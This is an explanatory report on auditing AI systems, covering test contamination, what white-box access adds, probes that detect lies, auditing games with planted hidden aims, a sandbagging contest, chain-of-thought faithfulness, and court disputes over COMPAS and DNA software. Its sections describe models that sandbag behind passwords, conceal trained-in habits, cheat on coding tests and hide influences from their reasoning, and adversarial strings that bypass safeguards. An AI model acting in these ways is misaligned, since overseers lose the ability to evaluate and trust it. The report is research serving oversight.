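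Disguising old questions costs less, and a tester can produce a new version for every run. The method works for software because a computer can confirm that the disguised program still behaves the same way, but it would be harder to apply to a question about history. Developers can also leave out questions that their model seems to have memorised. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7's main scores on SWE-bench tests. Outsiders then have to trust the developer's choice, and scores are no longer comparable between companies that leave out different questions.

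Delayed release lets outsiders check the questions after they have been used for testing. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish their problems by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-source models reached 95%. They also withheld a few problems from every model. These would help reveal whether a company had trained on the rest, because its model would do worse on the withheld ones. But people who rely on the scores before the release date can't check the questions for errors, and a safety test may never be safe to publish if its questions would help someone make a weapon.

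The other option is for a custodian to keep the questions and run the test for everyone, as NIST already does with hidden data in its evaluation programme. The FrontierMath dispute showed why a custodian should disclose who pays for the test and who has seen it. The custodian can also publish sample questions, its scoring rules and the number of tests it will run, and have specialists check the remaining questions under a confidentiality agreement.

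Even a careful custodian has trouble keeping questions from the developer, because a commercial model usually runs on the developer's own computers, which receive every question the tester sends. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, dealt with this in the first two versions by dividing the puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can practise on the public sets. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, whose developers could in principle keep the puzzles they receive. The private set is for a contest in which entrants submit their programs and the organisers run them without an internet connection. This protects the puzzles much better, but to have a commercial model tested this way, a company would have to give the tester a copy of it, including the weights, or let the tester run it on sealed machines that the company can't read.

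## Experiments on how much extra access improves testing

Giving testers a copy of a model, or a sealed machine to run it on, carries risks, so it matters how much this access improves the tests. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that testers who see only a model's answers will miss serious faults. They noted that Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They called Google's claim unsubstantiated, but their paper surveyed techniques and didn't measure how much each level of access improves an audit. Other researchers have since tried to measure this.

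### Varying access, data and computing together

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the tester's job. They varied how far into a model the probe had access, how much data it had, and the probe's size, which represented the tester's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's approval rates for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data and showed the probe between 4 and 100 of each one's decisions. Showing the probe more decisions cut its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the probe was reasonably large. Using a larger probe cut the error by 2 to 10 points. Showing it the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, cut the error by only 1 to 3 points.

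The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so a tester can estimate it from the answers alone. If a lender approves half of each group, a tester who compares two people from each will typically be off by 50 percentage points, and one who compares 50 from each will typically be off by 10. Access to the model's hidden layers is a poor substitute for testing more people, because the gap depends on who applies as well as on how the model works.

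In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's decision on a different input, as if a lender asked about one applicant had run the model on a similar applicant who would get the opposite result. The probe had to tell real answers from swapped ones. When it saw only yes/no decisions, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of training examples. To catch a false "approved", it would have had to predict the model's real answer. On average, access to the raw score behind the decision raised its AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first another 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and keeps details of the applicant that later layers lose.

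This developer chose substitutes whose scores were about as far from the cut-off as the real applicant's. When the researchers left out that step, the substitutes fell so close to the cut-off that the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection. A real developer could also forge the hidden layers, though that is harder than changing one answer. But the probe was applied to each answer separately. A tester who compared answers, as in the search for incoherent pairs, might do better than chance even with yes/no decisions.

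The third task was to detect lies by four language models whose weights anyone can download, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The models said whether simple statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. One lie described the city of Bishkek as a kind of Kyrgyz food. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probe.

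| What the probe sees | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the probabilities of its words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With access to one hidden layer, a tester scored 0.92 from 100 replies, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 replies without it. Combining the hidden layer with 3,000 replies raised the score to 0.98. Deeper layers added little. The 0.90 already depends on grey-box access, since a tester with only the text scored 0.86.

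The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. For probes that read every layer and were trained on 3,000 replies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, a user announced a harmful purpose and the model gave a wrong answer to a question about weapons. There, the probes did no better than guessing for two of the three language models. More training examples made probes with hidden layers slightly worse on new lies but slightly improved those without.

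This is probably because the researchers recorded the hidden layers while the model was still under instruction to deceive. The probe may have learned partly to recognise the instruction, which would not help it detect lies the model told without one. Testers rarely know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well the probe would work for them.

The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, which are far simpler than commercial systems. All the probes learned from cases where the researchers knew the right answer, such as thousands of replies labelled as lies, and real testers seldom have these. In the first task, "data" meant the number of decisions collected from the model under test, but in the others it meant the number of labelled examples the probe could learn from. Better probes might score higher with the same access, so the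 scores are a minimum for what each level allows.

### Trading access for queries

A developer that refuses to open its model may be able to offer the tester something else instead. Goyal and colleagues argue that access, data and computing can partly replace one another, at a rate that depends on the task. For the gap between groups, a developer could keep its hidden layers private and allow more queries, and the tester would usually be better off. For swapped answers, this trade doesn't work if the tester gets only yes/no decisions, because no amount of data lifted the probe above chance.

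For lies, whether more replies could make up for having no access to hidden layers depended on the model. With Mistral's model, 3,000 replies without hidden layers scored 0.88, while 100 replies with one hidden layer scored 0.85. With Qwen's model, the scores were 0.88 and 0.98. A regulator who based an access rule on one of these models would get it wrong for the other.

Extra queries also reveal more of the developer's model. A lender that offered 100 yes/no decisions instead of its weights would reveal fairly little, but 100 exact scores would reveal the whole model, since eleven are enough to copy it. Developers who fear distillation may be just as reluctant to allow thousands of similar prompts.

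### Looking for planted faults in medical models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well an AI auditor could find faults in models by querying them. They trained eight models on stroke patients' records to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies with one fault each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group, some treated a known danger as a benefit, and others had a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could invent patients and see the raw score for each, which is grey-box access in this report's terms.

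The auditor found the planted fault in 69 of 72 attempts. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A script written by people who knew what kinds of fault to look for found all 24 faults. The auditor's instructions also named the three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find a fault nobody had thought of.

The auditor also reported many problems that were false or trivial. The researchers could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures described something real but very small, while 15% of the 1,089 matched nothing the researchers could find. The auditor listed more problems for models without a planted fault (17 on average) than for models with one (10). When it found the planted fault, it almost always listed it first. Someone who read only the top of each list would therefore have caught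 nearly all the planted faults the auditor found, but would also have seen a supposed fault in most of the models without one.

For two of the neural networks, Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights. With them, it wrote formulas that accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' scores, barely more than the 94.7% it reached from queries alone. Neither network had a planted fault, so the comparison doesn't show whether weights would have helped to find one. The stroke models also had only 25 inputs, which a tester can explore far more thoroughly than everything a person might type into a chatbot.

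### Looking for hidden aims

A language model may also have habits that its training has taught it to conceal. In 2025, Marks and colleagues organised an "auditing game" in which four teams looked for a hidden aim that the organisers had trained into a model. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could use the model only through an ordinary remote connection. Goyal and colleagues point out that the successful teams had access to the weights and training data. This result favours deeper access, but only one team had restricted access. The game also doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped, and searching the training data may be enough to reveal a hidden aim.

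Bricken and colleagues then made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to a much wider range of models. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to confess. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

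With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the tested model's internals. Each had a second AI model write many varied prompts. One prompt might force the tested model to begin its reply with certain words, and another might have it continue text outside the chat format. A person at a chat window can't do either, so even testers who look only at outputs may need special permission from the developer.

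Tools that read or changed the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to test, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. A tool that reads the model's internals pointed to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have followed the clue, so the low scores partly reflect the tester's skill. Still, a developer can reasonably ask what testers will do with access they can't yet use well.

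How much access to a model's internals helps testers seems to depend largely on whether the model's own explanations are true. *Pando* (2026) varied this deliberately. When models explained their decisions faithfully, questioning them worked at least as well as every method that used internals. When the explanations were missing or false, some internal methods helped, especially those based on gradients, but most still failed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender or age in models for clinical use. Auditors who saw only outputs did best on the models that stated the bias in their written reasoning, with a strong correlation of 0.79. Readable reasoning can therefore partly substitute for internal access, so a developer that hides the reasoning from testers weakens its own case for withholding the internals.

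In all these games, researchers had planted the fault. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted habits will help with ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training may also leave unusually clear traces inside a model. If so, the internal tools would do even worse on natural faults.

### Models that underperform on purpose

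A model that deliberately does badly on a test for dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, could appear safer than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but two had odd habits, such as using double negatives or suddenly changing language, and the third was a small model padded to look like a large one. A second team had to pick out the sandbaggers.

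In the first round, the testers had the models' weights and could examine their activations, but couldn't train them. After up to 160 hours of work, they had classified one of the five models correctly. Guessing by coin toss would get two or three right on average. They were more than 90% confident that each honest model was sandbagging, and they concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

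The testers had relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. Cedar had learned to imitate the mistakes of a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked natural. A deception probe gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but the testers didn't trust it enough to change their minds. Their caution was understandable, since in other models the probes also reacted to harmless double negatives.

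In the second round, the testers had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on one correct solution to a test problem and checked whether its score on the whole test rose. Cedar's score rose sharply, and the testers identified it as a sandbagger. Their total was still only two out of five, partly because they ran out of time. When the organisers later tried the method on the other sandbagger's weak subject, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

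Training on one example restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But some honest models also improved, in one case by 10 points, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This may not matter much in a test of dangerous abilities, because the tester mainly needs to know what the model can do, and training shows this whether or not the earlier failures were deliberate. However, training requires a correct solution, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

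These numbers come from one team of testers and two sandbaggers built from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues think a password may be easier to get around than underperformance that results from a model's own reasoning, but testers might be able to read such reasoning in the model's written output. In an easier practice game, reading the answers and trying prompts had mostly worked.

### Which questions need internals

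The experiments on lies and sandbagging support Casper and colleagues, because the outputs were false or revealed little. The experiments on group differences and stroke models count against a general rule that rigorous audits need white-box access. A tester who wants to know how often a model is wrong, how differently it treats two groups or how its decisions change with a particular input can usually find out from enough well-chosen queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because such access shows how the system actually behaves. Black-box access loses that advantage if the developer can replace the system's answers.

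Casper and colleagues argue that a tester who understood a model's calculations could rule out some failures, which queries alone can never do. This part of their case remains untested. In nearly all of these experiments, there was something for the testers to find. So far, deeper access has not made it easy to declare a model safe. The auditor of the stroke models reported faults in most of the clean ones, and the British testers wrongly flagged all three honest models even though they had access to the weights.

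Access to a model's internals also helps testers find rare failures. Strings of apparent nonsense sometimes bypass a language model's safeguards. A tester limited to queries is unlikely to find these strings, but one with the weights can calculate them. Casper and colleagues also note that a black-box tester can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Finding out what would happen if the filter failed requires testing the model without it, but doesn't require access to the weights.

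Testers may not need full access to a model even when its outputs are not enough. In the lie-detection task, access to one hidden layer helped nearly as much as access to six. The training that exposed Cedar would not require a developer to hand over its weights, since OpenAI already let customers train GPT-3.5 remotely while keeping the weights on its own servers.

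## Experiments on whether people understand what they are shown

The British sandbagging contest showed that disclosure only helps if somebody can use it. People are poor judges of whether they understand what they are shown well enough to use it, so researchers have to test what they do with the information.

Suppose the lender shows its loan officers the eleven numbers. An officer who understands the model should be able to predict its score for a new applicant and notice when a score is wrong, for instance because a missed payment was the bank's mistake. The officer should also know when to rely on the model, so as to accept its advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An officer who accepts every score never catches a mistake, so the rate at which people follow a model is a poor measure of understanding.

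### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the lender's, multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. Some participants used a model with two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others used one with eight. Half of the participants could see the weights. The models' predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

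In the first experiment, 998 people were each shown a model and guessed its predictions before seeing them. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed most accurately. The reported statistics imply that they beat the other groups by about 0.9 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another), which is a large effect. Their model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so they could calculate the prediction themselves. But people who saw all eight weights of a larger model guessed less accurately than every other group, including those who saw no weights.

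The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because it added the full $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this less than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and by about 0.3 in a second experiment with lower prices. For ordinary apartments, people with the simple visible model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the complex hidden one. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

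Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were busy with the weights overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In a third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights did no worse than the others at correcting it. In the fourth, some participants got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The warning improved estimates by about a third of a standard deviation, and among participants who got it, those who saw the weights no longer differed significantly from those who didn't.

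These participants were members of the public pricing one apartment after another, which is different from a tester's job. The researchers, who were looking for a fault and had time to think, invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see the large weight on bathrooms and knew it would cause a mistake. Seeing that weight helped them, although it distracted the participants.

### What specialists make of explanation tools

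Experts also misread what they see. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use tools for explaining models. The researchers had planted six problems in an income-prediction model and its data. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six, but rated their confidence that they understood the tools' charts at 5.6 out of 7. Ten of the 11 realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but only one noticed that "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" were two names for the same category.

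For one problem, the researchers had changed the ages of some high earners to 38, as a careless analyst might when filling gaps in the data. The chart showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw false charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but considered it just as ready for use as the others did. Overall, about two thirds thought the model was ready. No more than 5.6% could accurately explain what the scores on any of the charts meant.

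About half of those surveyed used a readable model of the same type as the pneumonia model, and the rest used SHAP, a post-hoc method, on boosted trees. Those with the readable model read the charts more accurately and with less effort. People with more experience of machine learning also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. This suggests that training might help, although experienced people may differ from beginners in other ways.

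SHAP divides a model's prediction among its inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added to those already known, taken over the possible orders of adding them. Someone has to decide what an unknown input counts as. In the loan model, living in the flagged district contributes −0.9 to the sum *s* if "unknown" means an ordinary district. If a fifth of applicants live in flagged districts and "unknown" means the average applicant, the contribution is −0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.72. Both figures are correct, but a loan officer who sees only one cannot know that the other exists.

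*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of this method. In the study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 reviews of cases such as suspicious payments. None of the versions made people's decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but the explanations made people more confident. The usual technical measures of an explanation's quality, including faithfulness to the model, did not predict whether people would find it clear or useful. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, so they had little reason to want this result.

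### Knowing when to rely on a model

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. Effects are given in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, with a small correction. People working with an AI system did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI, by 0.23.

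Whether people improved an AI system's results depended on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment, an AI system spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the system alone. When identifying birds, the AI system again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review is least reliable where the AI system is better than its reviewers.

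On average across all these experiments, explanations made no significant difference. The average covers very different tasks and types of explanation, so some explanations could help while others do harm. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most people had used a language model that could explain itself in fluent sentences.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people judged a language model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI system's help and rated its explanations as useful. They reported using the explanations only slightly more often when the system was right (55.5% of the time) than when it was wrong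 (48.1%).

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether people notice flaws in a model's written reasoning. They took reasoning about moral questions, such as whether the behaviour in a picture was acceptable, and added one type of error to some of it. Each of 800 people read one example and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
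|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Since 15.5% of readers reported an error where there was none, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing too. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in reasoning that six models had written themselves. Confident wording such as "without doubt" cut the odds that a reader would report an error by nearly 40%, but hardly changed how much people trusted the model. People mostly trusted the reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion. Moral questions may make this worse, because readers can't check the answer as they could for a sum. But the researchers asked everyone directly about errors, and people reading for their own purposes might notice fewer.

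### Explanations designed to mislead

Unlike the explanations above, which were meant to help, the ones Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built in *How do I fool you?* were meant to deceive. They first asked 47 law students what a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't consider. The students most wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates, and they objected most to race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail time and missed court dates.

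They also wrote a set of rules to explain this model. The rules mentioned jail and missed court dates but not race or gender, and still gave the same answer as the model in 98.2% of cases. This was possible because other facts in the records could stand in for race and gender. If all the women in a set of records rented their homes and all the men owned theirs, a rule about renting would lead to the same decisions as a rule about gender.

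Of the students who saw the real model, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to use it, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading rules and 10% of those who saw a more accurate set that included all four facts. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Most of the students looked for race and gender, as a careful auditor would, and drew a sensible conclusion from false information.

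These rules are harder to expose than the bouncer's excuse for a single refusal, because they fit nearly all the decisions on record. A tester could still expose them by finding an incoherent pair of defendants who differ only in race or gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with six more students, who could ask for different explanations of the same model, including how it treated people of different races, and only one of the six trusted the model.

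### Is the explanation true of the model?

Developers can also mislead people by accident if they use an explanation method that doesn't reflect the model. Some methods explain an image classifier's decision by highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. A tester can check such a method by replacing the model's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything the model has learned. If the method still highlights the same parts, it was responding to the picture, and the highlights don't show how the trained model reached its answer.

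Researchers can change a language model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by inserting mistakes and rewording the reasoning, among other changes. If a model gives the same answer after an essential step is broken, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Some models relied heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks.

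A more direct test uses hints. As *CRoS* (2026) describes it, researchers take questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint that points to a wrong answer. They then count how often the model admits that the hint influenced it:

faithfulness = (answers that switched to the hint, with the hint acknowledged) / (all answers that switched to the hint)

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 200 and the reasoning mentions it in ten of those cases, the score is 25%, because the 160 unchanged answers don't count. A good score doesn't show that a model's reasoning would also mention influences nobody has thought to test, such as an applicant's district.

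Models trained to reason at length before answering have generally been more faithful in explaining their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three such models were much more faithful than models without this training, though the study used only one kind of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked at ordinary questions without hints and also found these models more faithful, but not perfectly so. A model's explanations may be unfaithful if it gives the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, if a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answers yes again when the rivers are swapped, and argues well for both answers, at least one of the arguments is probably not its real reason.

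By October 2026, researchers had a better idea of when written reasoning can be trusted. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on eleven models. Some of the hints given to the models stated an answer, while others gave a calculation that led to one. Models could copy a stated answer without mentioning it, but when they had to work the answer out, their reasoning showed the calculation. A tester can therefore rely more on written reasoning to reveal a complicated plan than to reveal a simple bias, such as marking an applicant down for living in a particular district, which a model can do without writing anything down.

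Checking the final answers won't show which reasoning to trust. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. It also found that models tended to be less certain of an answer if it depended on steps that shouldn't have mattered, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. A tester who can see output probabilities might therefore look more closely at answers with low certainty.

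Reasoning can also reveal what a model did and still mislead a reader who doesn't know the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested older models on tasks that required them to stick to a source text, including texts they might object to. In 65.1% of the cases with texts of this kind, Claude Sonnet argued in its reasoning against following the text and then departed from it. GPT-4o typically departed from the text without mentioning this in its reasoning. The paper describes Claude's behaviour as more dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible. However, GPT-4o's silence is worse for a tester who has the original instructions, because Claude's reasoning at least reveals the problem. Readers are also worst at finding omissions, as shown by the participants who overlooked missing steps.

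### Does seeing lead to knowing?

Before most of these experiments, Ananny and Crawford argued in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that people expect too much of transparency. They argued that people can see how a system works without understanding it, and can understand it without being able to hold its owners to account, although the usual case for transparency assumes that each step leads to the next.

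People may see everything about a system and still not understand it. Engineers with complete access to image-recognition systems have been unable to say where certain errors came from. A company can also make understanding harder by disclosing too much, as when an organisation answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. Even full disclosure of code and data shows a system at only one moment, and the system may keep changing. People who do understand a system may still lack the power to act. Companies that trade in personal data, for example, have survived a good deal of public exposure.

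Ananny and Crawford therefore want investigators to examine a system's code as well as the people and institutions that use it, such as the branch staff who overrule the score in the loan case. They also point out that people learn how complicated things work by experimenting with them.

The experiments support the claim that seeing is not the same as understanding. But Ananny and Crawford's article is theoretical and doesn't measure how often transparency fails or how much it helps when it works. They conclude that looking inside a system is sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient, which leaves many cases in which a tester needs to look inside and then do something more. The gap between seeing and understanding also depends on what people see and when, which a designer can change.

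### Designs that helped people catch errors

One successful change is to make people think before they see the model's answer, as in the third apartment experiment. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that they reduced overreliance in a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues. They take effort, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, and people may not like them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) quotes a study in which people coped best with a model's mistakes under the conditions they "preferred and trusted the least". A company that chooses explanations by customer preference could therefore pick the ones that least protect customers from the model's mistakes.

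Explanations also work better if people can check them against something. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people answered questions with the help of AI systems, and explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between their own answers and the system's by 12%. Access to sources may also help people identify wrong answers, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, but citations can raise trust even when the source barely supports the claim, so people have to open the source to benefit from it.

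The effect of explanations also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on visual puzzles and on questions from the American law school entrance exam. On the puzzles, seeing the AI system's answer made people more accurate, and adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. On the exam questions, people given a language model's explanations were the most likely of any group both to accept correct answers and to overrule wrong ones. This may be because an exam question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, but the study didn't test that possibility.

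Warnings about unusual cases take less work to produce than explanations, and they worked well in the apartment experiment. A lender could train a second program to flag applicants unlike any in its records, and ask officers to write down their own decision on those applicants before seeing the score. To test this, it could slip in some applications with known errors and count how many the officers catch.

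## Court cases and outside checks of proprietary products

A judge who receives a risk score for a defendant is in the same position as the loan officer, except that more is at stake and the judge usually can't see the weights. Some American defendants have asked how such scores work, or to see the code of programs that interpret DNA, and the owners have replied that these are trade secrets. A few of the disputes ended with an outside expert reading the code.

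### A sentence and a secret score

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the program Rudin compared with three simple rules, rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned this when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

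Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that judges should never consider COMPAS in sentencing. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he couldn't check the score because Northpointe, the program's developer, wouldn't reveal how it weighed the factors. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

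Loomis lost. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he had seen the same report as the sentencing judge. It listed 21 questions and their answers, including the number of his earlier arrests (12), and he could have corrected any wrong answers. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

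People can confirm that a model's inputs are correct without learning how the model uses them. A loan applicant who confirms that the lender has the right income and missed payments still doesn't know about the −0.9 for the flagged district. Similarly, in the Loomis case, Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. They couldn't settle the question because the method was secret, and the court approved the use of gender as an aid to accuracy without finding out who was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also turned down a brief from Northpointe.

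The court ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must include warnings that the method is secret, that scores describe groups, that some studies have raised questions about racial bias, that nobody had yet validated the program for Wisconsin, and that it was not developed for sentencing. These warnings are the same for every defendant. They may help much less than the warning in the apartment experiment, which pointed to something odd about the specific apartment.

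Researchers could still test COMPAS's accuracy by comparing its scores with later arrests. A 2010 Californian study found that COMPAS met the usual standard for predicting general reoffending but not for predicting violence. Journalists who analysed about 10,000 cases in Florida found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants, a finding Northpointe disputed. But Loomis couldn't learn from such studies why his own score was high.

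Northpointe did not have to reveal anything. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by the seller, equivant, presents the Wisconsin court's ruling as an endorsement and quotes its conclusion that proper use of COMPAS does not violate a defendant's rights.

### A function the laboratory had not reported

DNA from a crime scene often comes from several people, with some fragments missing and others added by contamination. Analysts then can't simply match it to a suspect. They use software to calculate a likelihood ratio:

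*LR* = Pr(*E* | the defendant contributed) / Pr(*E* | someone unrelated contributed instead)

*E* is the DNA evidence. A ratio of 156 means that this evidence is 156 times as probable if the defendant contributed to the sample as if they didn't. It doesn't mean that the odds that the defendant contributed are 156 to 1, because those odds also depend on the other evidence.

The program calculates a ratio for each of several places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies the ratios together. Suppose 14 loci give a combined ratio of 500 and the fifteenth gives 0.1, which favours the defendant. The overall ratio is then 50, but it would be 500 if the program left out the fifteenth locus. New York City's crime laboratory describes ratios from 10 to 100 as "moderate" support for the prosecution and those from 100 to 1,000 as "strong", so the omission would change what a jury hears.

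The laboratory used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in about 1,350 cases from 2011. For years it refused to show defence lawyers the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered it to show the code to the defence in the case of Kevin Johnson, whom prosecutors had charged with possessing guns. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer working for the defence, found a function that dropped a locus whenever the frequencies of the gene variants seen there added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations. The laboratory had not mentioned this function in its published descriptions of FST.

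Earlier tests had missed this partly because the program had changed. New York State's forensic science commission approved FST based on a study of 439 mixtures with known contributors. Soon after it began using FST, the laboratory found a mathematical problem, took the program offline and rewrote parts of it. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the laboratory ran a "performance check" on the new version, but neither repeated the full study nor told the commission. The laboratory therefore analysed most of the evidence with a version the commission had not approved.

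Likelihood ratios are also hard to test from outside because nobody knows their correct values, whereas a police force can compare a breathalyser's reading with a blood test. A tester who knows whose DNA is in a mixture can tell that a ratio below 1 for a true contributor supports the wrong conclusion, but can't tell whether a ratio of 500 should have been 50.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the function's effect by running FST with and without it on the laboratory's own 439 mixtures. The function dropped data from 104 of them. The verbal label changed in 36 (2.9%) of 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed to the mixture. In comparisons with people who hadn't contributed, the function often discarded information that favoured them. The researchers found no evidence that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage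 defendants, and blamed sloppy repairs.

Adams was one of the researchers, and two others worked for the Legal Aid Society, which had fought for access to FST. But the code is now public, so others can repeat the test. The researchers could use the mixtures only because the laboratory had handed over the data on paper after an earlier lawsuit, and the defence team had scanned and partly transcribed it. Code review had revealed the function, but measuring the harm required running the program on known samples.

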